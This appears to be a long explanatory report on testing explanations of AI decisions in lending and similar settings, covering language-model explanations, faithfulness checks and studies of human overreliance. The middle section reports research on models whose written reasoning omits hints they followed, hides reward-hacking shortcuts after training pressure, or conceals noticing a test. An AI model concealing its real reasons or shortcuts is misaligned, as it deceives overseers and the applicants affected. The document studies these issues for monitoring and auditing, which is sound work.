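A well-written explanation can score highly even if its writer knew nothing about how the model reached its output. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the language model, the style of prompt and the attribution method. In some cases the language model received no attribution at all, only the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's past accuracy. Two language models then graded each explanation from 1 to 5:

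| Attribution supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

The attributions slightly improved the score for relevance to experts but no other score. The accuracy grade measured whether the text matched the information in the prompt, so an explanation could score well without describing how the forecasting model worked. Electricity use is also easy to guess about, since it is common knowledge that people use more heating in winter. In lending, too, a language model given only the fact that the lender refused an applicant with high debt could write a convincing explanation without any information about how much the debt affected the decision.

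The choice of language model mattered much more. Average scores ranged from 3.90 for Llama-3-8B, a small model, to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1. However, DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two graders and may have given its own explanations higher scores as a result. No people read the explanations, so the study measured neither real nor perceived understanding.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 online participants seven charts, including SHAP and LIME plots, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. With the explanation, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

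These figures measure perceived understanding, since nobody tested whether participants could answer questions about the model. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created only an illusion of understanding. Some of the extra trust may also have come from reading that the charts improve accuracy. The researchers prompted the language model to mention any accuracy improvements, and participants read in the circuit-board explanation that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People who saw the chart alone did not get this information.

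An organisation that adds generated text to its charts should therefore test what staff understand, as the Explanation Navigator experiment did, instead of relying on their ratings.

### Letting the language model decide

A language model that makes the decision can read letters and other documents that a scorecard cannot use. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) presents one such system, LEXMA, for US mortgage applications. LEXMA writes out its reasoning, then an explanation for the loan officer or the applicant, then "approve" or "deny".

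Cheng and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-5's explanations and decisions. When GPT-5's decision differed from the real lender's, they asked GPT-5 to diagnose its mistake and answer again. They then rewarded the small model for matching the real decisions. Because the model gives its explanation before its decision, they expected this reward to favour explanations based on the facts that matter.

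LEXMA's version for loan officers matched the real decision in 84.5% of test cases, compared with 87.5% and 88.1% for two boosted-tree models. GPT-5 without extra training matched it in 63.9% of cases, less than the roughly 75% that would result from approving everyone.

Three loan professionals, each with at least 14 years of experience, compared LEXMA's explanations with those of the untrained Qwen model. Each reviewed ten applications, and they preferred LEXMA's explanation in 24 of the 30 comparisons. They also rated how well each explanation conveyed the reasons for the decision, and LEXMA's averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for Qwen's. In a separate test, members of the public preferred the messages LEXMA wrote for applicants in 78% of 536 comparisons.

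These ratings also measure perceived quality. The professionals may have preferred LEXMA's explanations partly because they agreed with its decisions, which were right more often than the untrained model's. Their ratings can't show whether the stated reasons determined the decision. The public mortgage data leaves out detailed credit histories, so if a lender refused someone because of old unpaid debts, LEXMA could predict the refusal from other facts and give the applicant's income as the reason, which an experienced officer might find sensible.

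Making LEXMA's explanations friendlier seems to have changed its decisions too. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate part of LEXMA to write politely and simply to applicants, and report that this barely affected its decisions because the F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, stayed at 0.893. But one of those measures, the share of LEXMA's approvals that matched a real approval, fell from 89.8% to 83.0%, while the other, the share of real approvals that LEXMA also approved, rose from 88.9% to 96.7%.

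Since lenders had approved about 75% of the applications, these figures imply that the friendlier version approved about 88% of applicants, up from about 75% before the training. The version for loan officers approved about 74%. At least one applicant in eight would therefore be told they were approved while the loan officer saw a recommendation to refuse them. A lender can prevent this by making the decision once and giving the result to whichever model writes the message.

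### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model generates both its decision and its stated reasons as text, so the reasons can differ from what determined the decision. When someone asks it to explain a decision, it writes a likely continuation of the conversation. It has learned from training what a good reason for refusing a loan looks like, and it can give such a reason without reporting the calculation that produced the refusal. Reasons it writes after the decision can't have influenced that decision. Reasoning it writes beforehand, known as a chain of thought, can influence the decision, but so can other parts of the input.

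Researchers have tested this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards one of the answers, such as a note that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran similar tests on newer models, which write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet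 mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Later work suggests that task difficulty matters. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, which follows up an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues. The models often followed simple hints without including this in their written reasoning, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. When a model needs to write down its steps to solve a problem, those steps tend to show what it is using. Dhoot also found that how often a model follows hints does not predict how often its reasoning omits them, so an organisation has to test the particular model it uses.

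Lending and hiring decisions probably resemble the simple hints more than the difficult ones, because a model can react to a name or an age on a CV without writing anything down. A recruiter following a biased recommendation might see only acceptable reasons for it, such as a lack of experience.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading it could be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and final answers. But written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6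 Sol. A lender that plans to keep a model's reasoning as a record of its decisions should therefore retest that reasoning whenever the supplier changes the model.

### How training can hide the reasons

Organisations can make this problem worse by training a model to write more acceptable reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that did this by accident. Engineers meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

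Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning because, for example, a model penalised for writing about shortcuts could either take fewer of them or just stop writing about them. A lender could make the mistake of penalising such writing if it found that its model sometimes wrote "the applicant is close to retirement" and trained it never to mention age. The model might still count age against applicants, and the lender would have lost its clearest evidence of this.

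Penalising long reasoning can also make it less informative. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes an experiment in which a model had to keep track of a series of coin flips. When the researchers penalised length, the model began using abbreviations that readers could not interpret with certainty. A buyer who wants cheaper, faster answers may be encouraging suppliers to penalise length too.

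Rewarding a model only for correct answers is not a reliable solution either. Earlier studies found that this sometimes makes the model's written reasoning more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested several model families and found that the benefit depends strongly on the training data.

### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly, instead of relying on what it writes. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. These contain information about what the model is processing, but a person can't read them.

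Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into text using two copies of the model. One copy, V, learns to describe an activation h in words. The other, R, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both to

**minimise the difference between h and R(V(h))**

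A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so V learns to include it. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

In a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find signs that the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. They confirmed their findings with other methods. The descriptions can also include details the model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. This could help a lender discover that its model infers an applicant's gender from a letter that never states it, but it would not show whether the model uses that information in its decision.

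Other tools read out individual concepts instead of writing descriptions, and they can also produce misleading results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the latest version of one such tool, which filters out spurious words. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These tools also need access to the activations, which a lender usually doesn't have if it uses a supplier's model over the internet. The lender could use them on an open model, but would need specialists to interpret the results.

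### Changing one fact in the file

Any organisation that can run the model repeatedly can test its stated reasons by changing one fact in a file and checking whether the decision and the reasons change together. This is similar to planting a hint, but uses the organisation's own cases:

1. Choose some facts that should not affect the decision, such as the applicant's name, and some that should, such as a missed payment.
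2. Run each original file several times, because many language models give varying answers to the same prompt.
3. Change one fact, along with anything else that reveals it. A new name needs a new email address, and a new age may need a different graduation year.
4. Run the changed file equally often, then compare the scores, decisions and reasons.

| Did the result change? | Do the reasons mention the fact? | What this suggests |
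|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reasons match the model's behaviour, though the model may be using a fact it should ignore |
| Yes | No | The reasons leave out something that affected the result |
| No | Yes | The model may be citing a fact that made no difference |
| No | No | The fact probably has little effect in this file |

The test should compare scores as well as decisions, because a fact can affect the score without changing the decision, as the new job does for the applicant at 32%.

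Suppose a lender tests a language model on 200 files by swapping names typical of one ethnic group for names typical of another. The decision changes in six files when the lender runs the same file twice, and in 18 when it changes the name. In 15 of those 18, the same group does worse. If names made no difference, each group would be equally likely to do worse, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The lender would have good evidence that the model uses names, even if every explanation the model gives mentions only income and debt.

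Like a search for counterfactuals, the test can miss a bias that appears only when two facts change together, and it covers only the facts that someone thinks to change. A name can suggest sex, age and social class as well as ethnicity, so a lender may need several sets of names to find out which of these affect the model's output.

If the results and reasons don't change together, the organisation should not give the language model's stated reasons to applicants as the explanation for a decision. It could instead use a readable model to make the decision. The language model would then only extract facts from documents and write the letter, from a prompt that includes the readable model's actual reasons.

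## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A SHAP chart or a generated paragraph can be clear and still misdescribe the model. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar of researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people. An organisation can run four checks, in this order:

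| Check | Method | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Use the explanation to predict the model's output, then run the model | Wrong predictions near the cut-off or for one kind of applicant |
| Stability | Explain one case several times, then explain slightly different cases | The explanation changes more than it does between repeat runs, while the output barely moves |
| Agreement | Explain the same case with a second method | Different main reasons that nobody can account for |
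| Sensitivity to the model | Scramble the model and explain the case again | The explanation stays the same |

### Fidelity of a surrogate model

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. A surrogate model is a simple model that engineers fit to imitate an opaque one and show in its place. Fidelity is easiest to measure for a surrogate because both models give an output for every applicant.

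Suppose the invented lender shows its staff a plain weighted sum instead of its real formula. The closest such sum is **2.5 + 10D + 15M + 2N**, which LIME fits when it counts all eight possible applicants equally.

| Facts in the file | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% |
| High debt | 10% | 12.5% |
| Missed payment | 15% | 17.5% |
| New job | 7% | 4.5% |
| High debt, missed payment | 30% | 27.5% |
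| High debt, new job | 12% | 14.5% |
| Missed payment, new job | 17% | 19.5% |
| All three | 32% | 29.5% |

The surrogate is off by 2.5 points in every case. Its average squared error is 6.25 and the variance of the model's outputs is 88.5, so it explains 1 − 6.25/88.5, or about 93%, of the variance. At the lender's 20% limit, it also gives the same decision as the model in all eight cases.

If the lender lowers its limit to 19%, the surrogate refuses the applicant with a missed payment and a new job, because its estimate is 19.5%, while the model estimates 17% and approves. The 93% stays the same, so the lender has to measure how often the two agree on decisions at the limit it uses. It should also break the result down by type of applicant. If 2% of real applicants have just those two facts in their files, the surrogate agrees with the model on 98% of applicants overall but gets the decision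 wrong for everyone in that group.

### Fidelity of an attribution

An attribution has no output of its own to compare with the model's, so testers change some inputs and check whether the model responds as the attribution implies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight published tests into three kinds. The first compares the attributed shares with the size of the change in the output. The second removes the inputs identified in the explanation and checks whether the output changes a lot. The third keeps only those inputs and checks whether the output stays about the same. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

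This can happen even with tests of the same kind. For the applicant at 32%, the Shapley values were 10 for high debt, 15 for the missed payment and 2 for the new job, while the narrow version of LIME gave 15, 20 and 2. Each set of shares predicts how far the risk should fall when facts change to "no":

| Facts changed to "no" | Real fall | Shapley prediction | LIME prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 15 | 10 | 15 |
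| Missed payment | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| High debt and missed payment | 25 | 25 | 35 |

A tester would choose LIME when changing one fact at a time and the Shapley values when changing both facts together. *DocXEval* (2026) compared explanation methods for models that read documents. Some fidelity measures ranked the methods in moderately similar orders, but two showed no correlation with the rest.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on the claim in the explanation. They apply this to a proposal by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that refusal notices name the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 to an applicant's score, on the model's internal scale, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that lists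 two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that entry were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is present, and both are, changing only one has no effect, so neither appears to matter. A lender should therefore write down the claim its explanation is meant to convey, such as "correcting these entries would help you most", and test it.

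### Stability under small changes

Two applicants with nearly identical files and results should get nearly identical explanations. Stumpf and colleagues say that an organisation needs separate measures of similarity for files and for explanations to test this, and that people may have to help define both. BMW ran such a test on its goodwill model by making tiny changes to mileage and repair costs.

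Kernel SHAP and LIME both use random samples, so their results vary even when nothing has changed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation first and used it as a baseline. The model used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed, replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, and explained the predictions for 120 people.

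Across six ways of drawing the bands, at most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. But between 45% and 94% of people kept the same prediction while their SHAP share for age changed by more than it did in 95% of comparisons between repeat runs. With LIME, the change in age's share exceeded the usual variation in only two of the six versions, partly because LIME varied more from run to run. The order of importance barely changed with SHAP, so a lender that reports only the top three reasons might never notice the problem. LIME's fit to the model near each person also stayed almost constant while its shares changed, so a good fidelity score does not rule out instability.

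Some of this movement was legitimate because the model received a different age, so perfect stability is the wrong goal. In the lender's model, a missed payment adds 10 points for someone without high debt and 20 for someone with it. An explanation that ignored this difference would be stable but wrong.

Retraining the model is a harder test of an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can be at once true of each model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties). Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income contain much the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the ratio. To be true of each model, the ranking has to change between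 them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order of features is unclear. This suits a manager who asks what matters in lending decisions generally, but is less suitable for a refused applicant, because the lender used only one of those models to decide their case.

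### When explanation methods disagree

Running a second explanation method is an obvious check, and practitioners already use it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of the shares assigned to inputs could not be compared between methods. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

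Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table applies them to two earlier attributions for the applicant at 32%. The first compared the applicant with someone who had none of the three facts, and the order was missed payment (15), high debt (10), new job (2). The second compared the applicant with someone who had also missed a payment, and the order was high debt (15), new job (2), missed payment (0).

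| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two inputs that appear in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but they must also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top two in both lists with the same direction | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same input, position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
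| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 1/3 |

These scores are poor, although both attributions are correct for their own reference case. Disagreement is therefore a reason to compare the two methods' settings before deciding that one is wrong. SHAP and LIME could also agree and share an error, since both rely on made-up applicants.

When Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on real data, the explanations differed more for German credit records, with 20 inputs, than for the COMPAS reoffending data, with seven. The differences were at least as large for neural networks as for logistic regression. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

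Practitioners had no good way to settle these conflicts. In a second study, 25 researchers and industry staff chose between conflicting explanations. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%) and that one explanation matched their intuition (32%). Going by intuition is risky because the check is meant to catch a model that behaves unexpectedly. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

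*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare staff from conflicting explanations, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that the explanations are true.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation method can pass the stability check even if its output does not depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this problem in methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture that a neural network relied on. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and runs the method again on the same picture. If the highlighted areas hardly change, they did not depend on what the network had learned.

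*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed this check although they had done well on other measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the explanations from another method, SplitLRP, were almost identical before and after.

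The test would work on the lender's model too. Suppose an engineer swaps the roles of high debt and the new job, making the formula 5 + 2D + 10M + 5N + 10MN. The applicant with all three facts still gets 32%, but the Shapley value for high debt should fall from 10 to 2 and the value for the new job should rise from 2 to 10. A language model that sees only the file and the 32% would get the same input as before, so the swap could not affect its explanation. A boosted-tree model has no layers of weights to randomise, but the lender can shuffle the outcomes in the training data and retrain the model, which is another version of the test from the 2018 paper.

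A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model, not that it is accurate, and whether a method passes can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed this version.

### What common attributions cannot guarantee

An attribution can pass all four checks and still not tell the reader what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this under three assumptions:

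- The attribution is complete and linear. "Complete" is another name for the efficiency rule for Shapley values (the shares add up to the whole difference). "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the share its own function would give it. SHAP meets both conditions.
- The input is a number that can go up or down from the applicant's value, and some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes in question.
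- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Reasonably large neural networks are.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether the predicted risk rises or falls as income increases slightly. Take the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models where it rises, and the lowest among all models where it falls. The theorem states that

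**lowest chance if rising + lowest chance if falling ≤ 1**

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

A model with income as its only input shows why. If the applicant's risk is 32% and the average is 22%, completeness requires income's share to be 10 percentage points. The share is the same whether risk rises or falls as income increases from the applicant's level, so readers cannot tell the direction from it.

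The theorem does not cover linear models, for which SHAP gives the right answer, or the lender's three yes/no facts. It also describes the worst case, and real models might be easier to explain. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including credit approvals. They tested how well explanation methods could identify whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so a lender that uses them should repeat the comparison on its own model.

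Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running the model again. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs, but answering one question about one applicant's income may take only a few.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to more methods and show when it stops applying. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other people. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and so are counterfactuals that reverse the decision but are not the nearest ones that do. Both become informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth.

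For example, an officer who reads shares of 10, 15 and 2, and knows that the model adds up three separate terms, can work out all its outputs from the reference case. An officer who reads the same shares but knows nothing else about the model cannot work out any other applicant's result. An organisation can therefore make an explanation more useful by stating how simple the model is, for instance how deep its trees are or which inputs can interact. The proofs do not show how much the reader learns, and with deep trees it may be very little.

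### Standard criteria and outside audits

There is no agreed set of tests. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications, many with overlapping names. To organize such criteria, Stumpf and colleagues give each one a definition, a source (the model or a person) and a type (objective or subjective), then choose among them by purpose. For an audit they select fidelity, stability, coverage of as many cases as possible, the auditor's actual understanding and the auditor's trust in the system. They do not set pass marks, and they acknowledge that fidelity has no single definition. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for only the result of one scrambling test, one measure of fidelity and one of stability, which a buyer could already put into a contract.

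An outside auditor may be unable to run any of these tests. An auditor who receives only explanations cannot take them as evidence of how the model works, because organisations can make explanations of a biased model look innocent. Receiving the decisions as well may not be enough. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that, like LIME's, describe the model's behaviour for people similar to the applicant. To check one, the auditor needs records of several such people. Suppose the explanation covers only people who match the applicant on 20 yes/no facts, and each fact is true of half the population, independently of the others. About one person in a million would match, so a sample of 100,000 decisions would probably contain nobody similar enough.

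Their proof does not cover SHAP, but Günther and colleagues show that even a large number of SHAP explanations can be uninformative about an unrestricted model. Auditors can learn more if they choose the cases themselves. *XAudit* (2022) analyses an auditor who submits cases and receives a decision and an explanation for each, and finds counterfactuals extremely helpful for testing whether a model is sensitive to a particular input. Auditors should therefore ask to run the model on cases they choose, and ask for the background data and settings behind the explanations. The organisation also has to keep a copy of each version of the model, or the auditor may test a different version from the one that made the decisions.

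## Testing whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still leave staff making the same mistakes. To find out whether it helps, an organisation has to compare people's decisions with and without it. It can measure whether people can predict the model's output for a new case, whether they notice when the model is wrong, and how many of their final decisions are correct. Many evaluations instead measure how satisfied people are with the explanation, which is easier but a poor guide to whether it helps them decide.

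### Satisfaction with empty explanations

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people's ratings distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 people in the US to choose the age at which fictional retirees should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to collect the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each. A third got no other help. Another third also read a real explanation, for instance that someone with a long life ahead should claim later because the monthly payments will be higher. The rest read a placebo, which repeated that this age would pay the most but gave no reason. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases with no explanations.

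People who had read real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebo explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. But the two groups that had read explanations rated their satisfaction with the software within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. An organisation that relied on this rating would have had no reason to prefer the real explanations.

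The evidence that real explanations beat placebos is stronger than the evidence that they beat no explanation. The advantage over no explanation was significant when the researchers scored answers by the bonus money they earned, but not when they used the error in years (p = 0.07). The participants also knew little about pensions. Shymanski and colleagues note that ratings from experts in a task may be more informative, so a loan officer's opinion of a credit explanation could be more useful than these ratings.

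### Following right advice and wrong advice

Suppose experts decide 100 yes/no cases with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, they follow 90% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 | 76 |
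| Right advice overruled | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 6 | 2 |
| **Correct decisions** | **78** | **78** |

A decision is correct if the expert follows right advice or overrules wrong advice, so there are 78 correct decisions both without explanations (72 + 6) and with them (76 + 2). A manager who tracks only accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference. One who tracks only how often staff accept the advice would see a rise from 86% to 94% and might call the project a success. Neither manager would see that overreliance, following the model when it is wrong, rose from 14 cases to 18.

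The same calculation works for any model that gives yes/no advice:

**accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)**

Here p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is the share of right advice that people follow, and b is the share of wrong advice they follow. Explanations improve accuracy only if p times the rise in a is larger than (1 − p) times the rise in b. In the example, 0.8 × 0.05 and 0.2 × 0.20 are both 0.04, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

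The same changes in behaviour would raise accuracy by almost four percentage points if the model were right 95% of the time, but lower it by five if the model were right 60% of the time. An explanation that only makes people follow the model more often will do well in a test that uses a very accurate model, but could do harm if the model later gets worse, for example because the economy changes.

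The experts in the example would also have done better by always following the model, which is right 80 times. To beat it, they would have to overrule wrong advice more times than correct advice, but they do the opposite both with and without explanations.

These counts do not show how often the model changed anyone's mind, because an expert who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Testers can find out by asking for a decision both before and after they show the advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) use this approach to define a positive consultation, in which someone switches from a wrong answer to the model's correct one, and a negative consultation, in which someone abandons a right answer for the model's wrong one. If the experts had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the advice in 9 of the 14 cases where they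 followed wrong advice, the model misled them in only five.

For numerical judgments, researchers often measure the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a loan officer first estimates an applicant's risk at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 32%, and settles on 26%, she has moved 6 of the 12 percentage points, so the weight is 0.5. Like the acceptance rate, the weight of advice measures how much the model influences people, so a high weight is good only if the model's advice is good.

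### The average effect across experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on accuracy. It is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 publications, and each experiment measured how many yes/no decisions people got right. Haag compared people who had a model with explanations to people who had no help, and separately to people who had the model without explanations.

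Haag expresses the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If experts' scores on 100 cases have a standard deviation of 8 correct decisions, an effect of 0.5 means 4 more correct decisions.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% range | Extra correct decisions per 100, if the standard deviation is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 4.2 |
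| Model with explanations against model alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.7 |
| The same, only experiments with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.4 |
| The same, only experiments with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 2.2 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the model's advice, with little added by explanations. If a supplier quotes the 0.52 as evidence for its explanations, most of that figure reflects the benefit of the predictions. Even the 0.09 may be too high, since the effect was smaller in the better experiments and not statistically significant in those with a low risk of bias. Common weaknesses included not reporting how the researchers had assigned people to groups, and dropping participants after the experiment had begun.

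The type of explanation made no reliable difference either. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions was statistically significant on its own, but the differences between the three could be due to chance, so this result isn't a good reason for an organisation to choose attributions over the other two.

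An average effect near zero can conceal explanations that help in one setting and harm in another. Haag found moderate variation among the 68 comparisons, and five unusual ones accounted for most of it. The meta-analysis also combines both kinds of mistake into one score, so it can't rule out that explanations often have the same effect as in the 100-case example. It leaves out experiments like the pension study, in which people read explanations after one task to do better on the next.

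### Catching mistakes in a transparent model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing when it fails. They ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only how they presented the model, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the presentation. Some people were given a model that was a weighted sum of two inputs, and others were given one with eight. In each group, half could read the weights and half saw a black box.

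In the original experiment, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two were unusual, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model got their prices badly wrong. People who could read the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it significantly more closely than other participants did when it was right. People who could read either model corrected its large mistakes less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same result.

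An explanation can help people predict a model's output and still make them worse at catching its errors. An organisation that tests only how well people predict the output could approve an explanation that increases overreliance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd details of the apartment. Their third and fourth experiments support this. In the third, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could read the model were no longer worse at correcting it. In the fourth, the disadvantage disappeared among people who saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. People who could read the eight-input model, which put the most information on the screen, also gave less accurate estimates overall. The researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence.

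Both remedies take little effort. A lender can have its officers make a provisional decision before they open the model's explanation, and can flag applicants who are unlike most of those in the training data. Loan officers may be less easily distracted than the public, but they have less time per case than a paid participant pricing twelve apartments.

Explanations may also lead people to feel less responsible for the result. In an experiment by Matschak and colleagues, 200 people sorted items by price with a model's help, some with an attribution for each recommendation and some without. Where explanations made the model seem more transparent, people were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. But explanations also led people to regard the model as more competent and assign it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more of these harmful switches. The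 researchers found no comparable effects on switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

The experiment varied only the explanations and measured people's trust and sense of responsibility with a questionnaire, so the link between those feelings and overreliance is a correlation. That correlation is still a reason for managers to be careful about how they introduce explanations. An officer who hears that the software "justifies its decisions" may conclude that justifying them is no longer part of the job.

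### SHAP at an employment service

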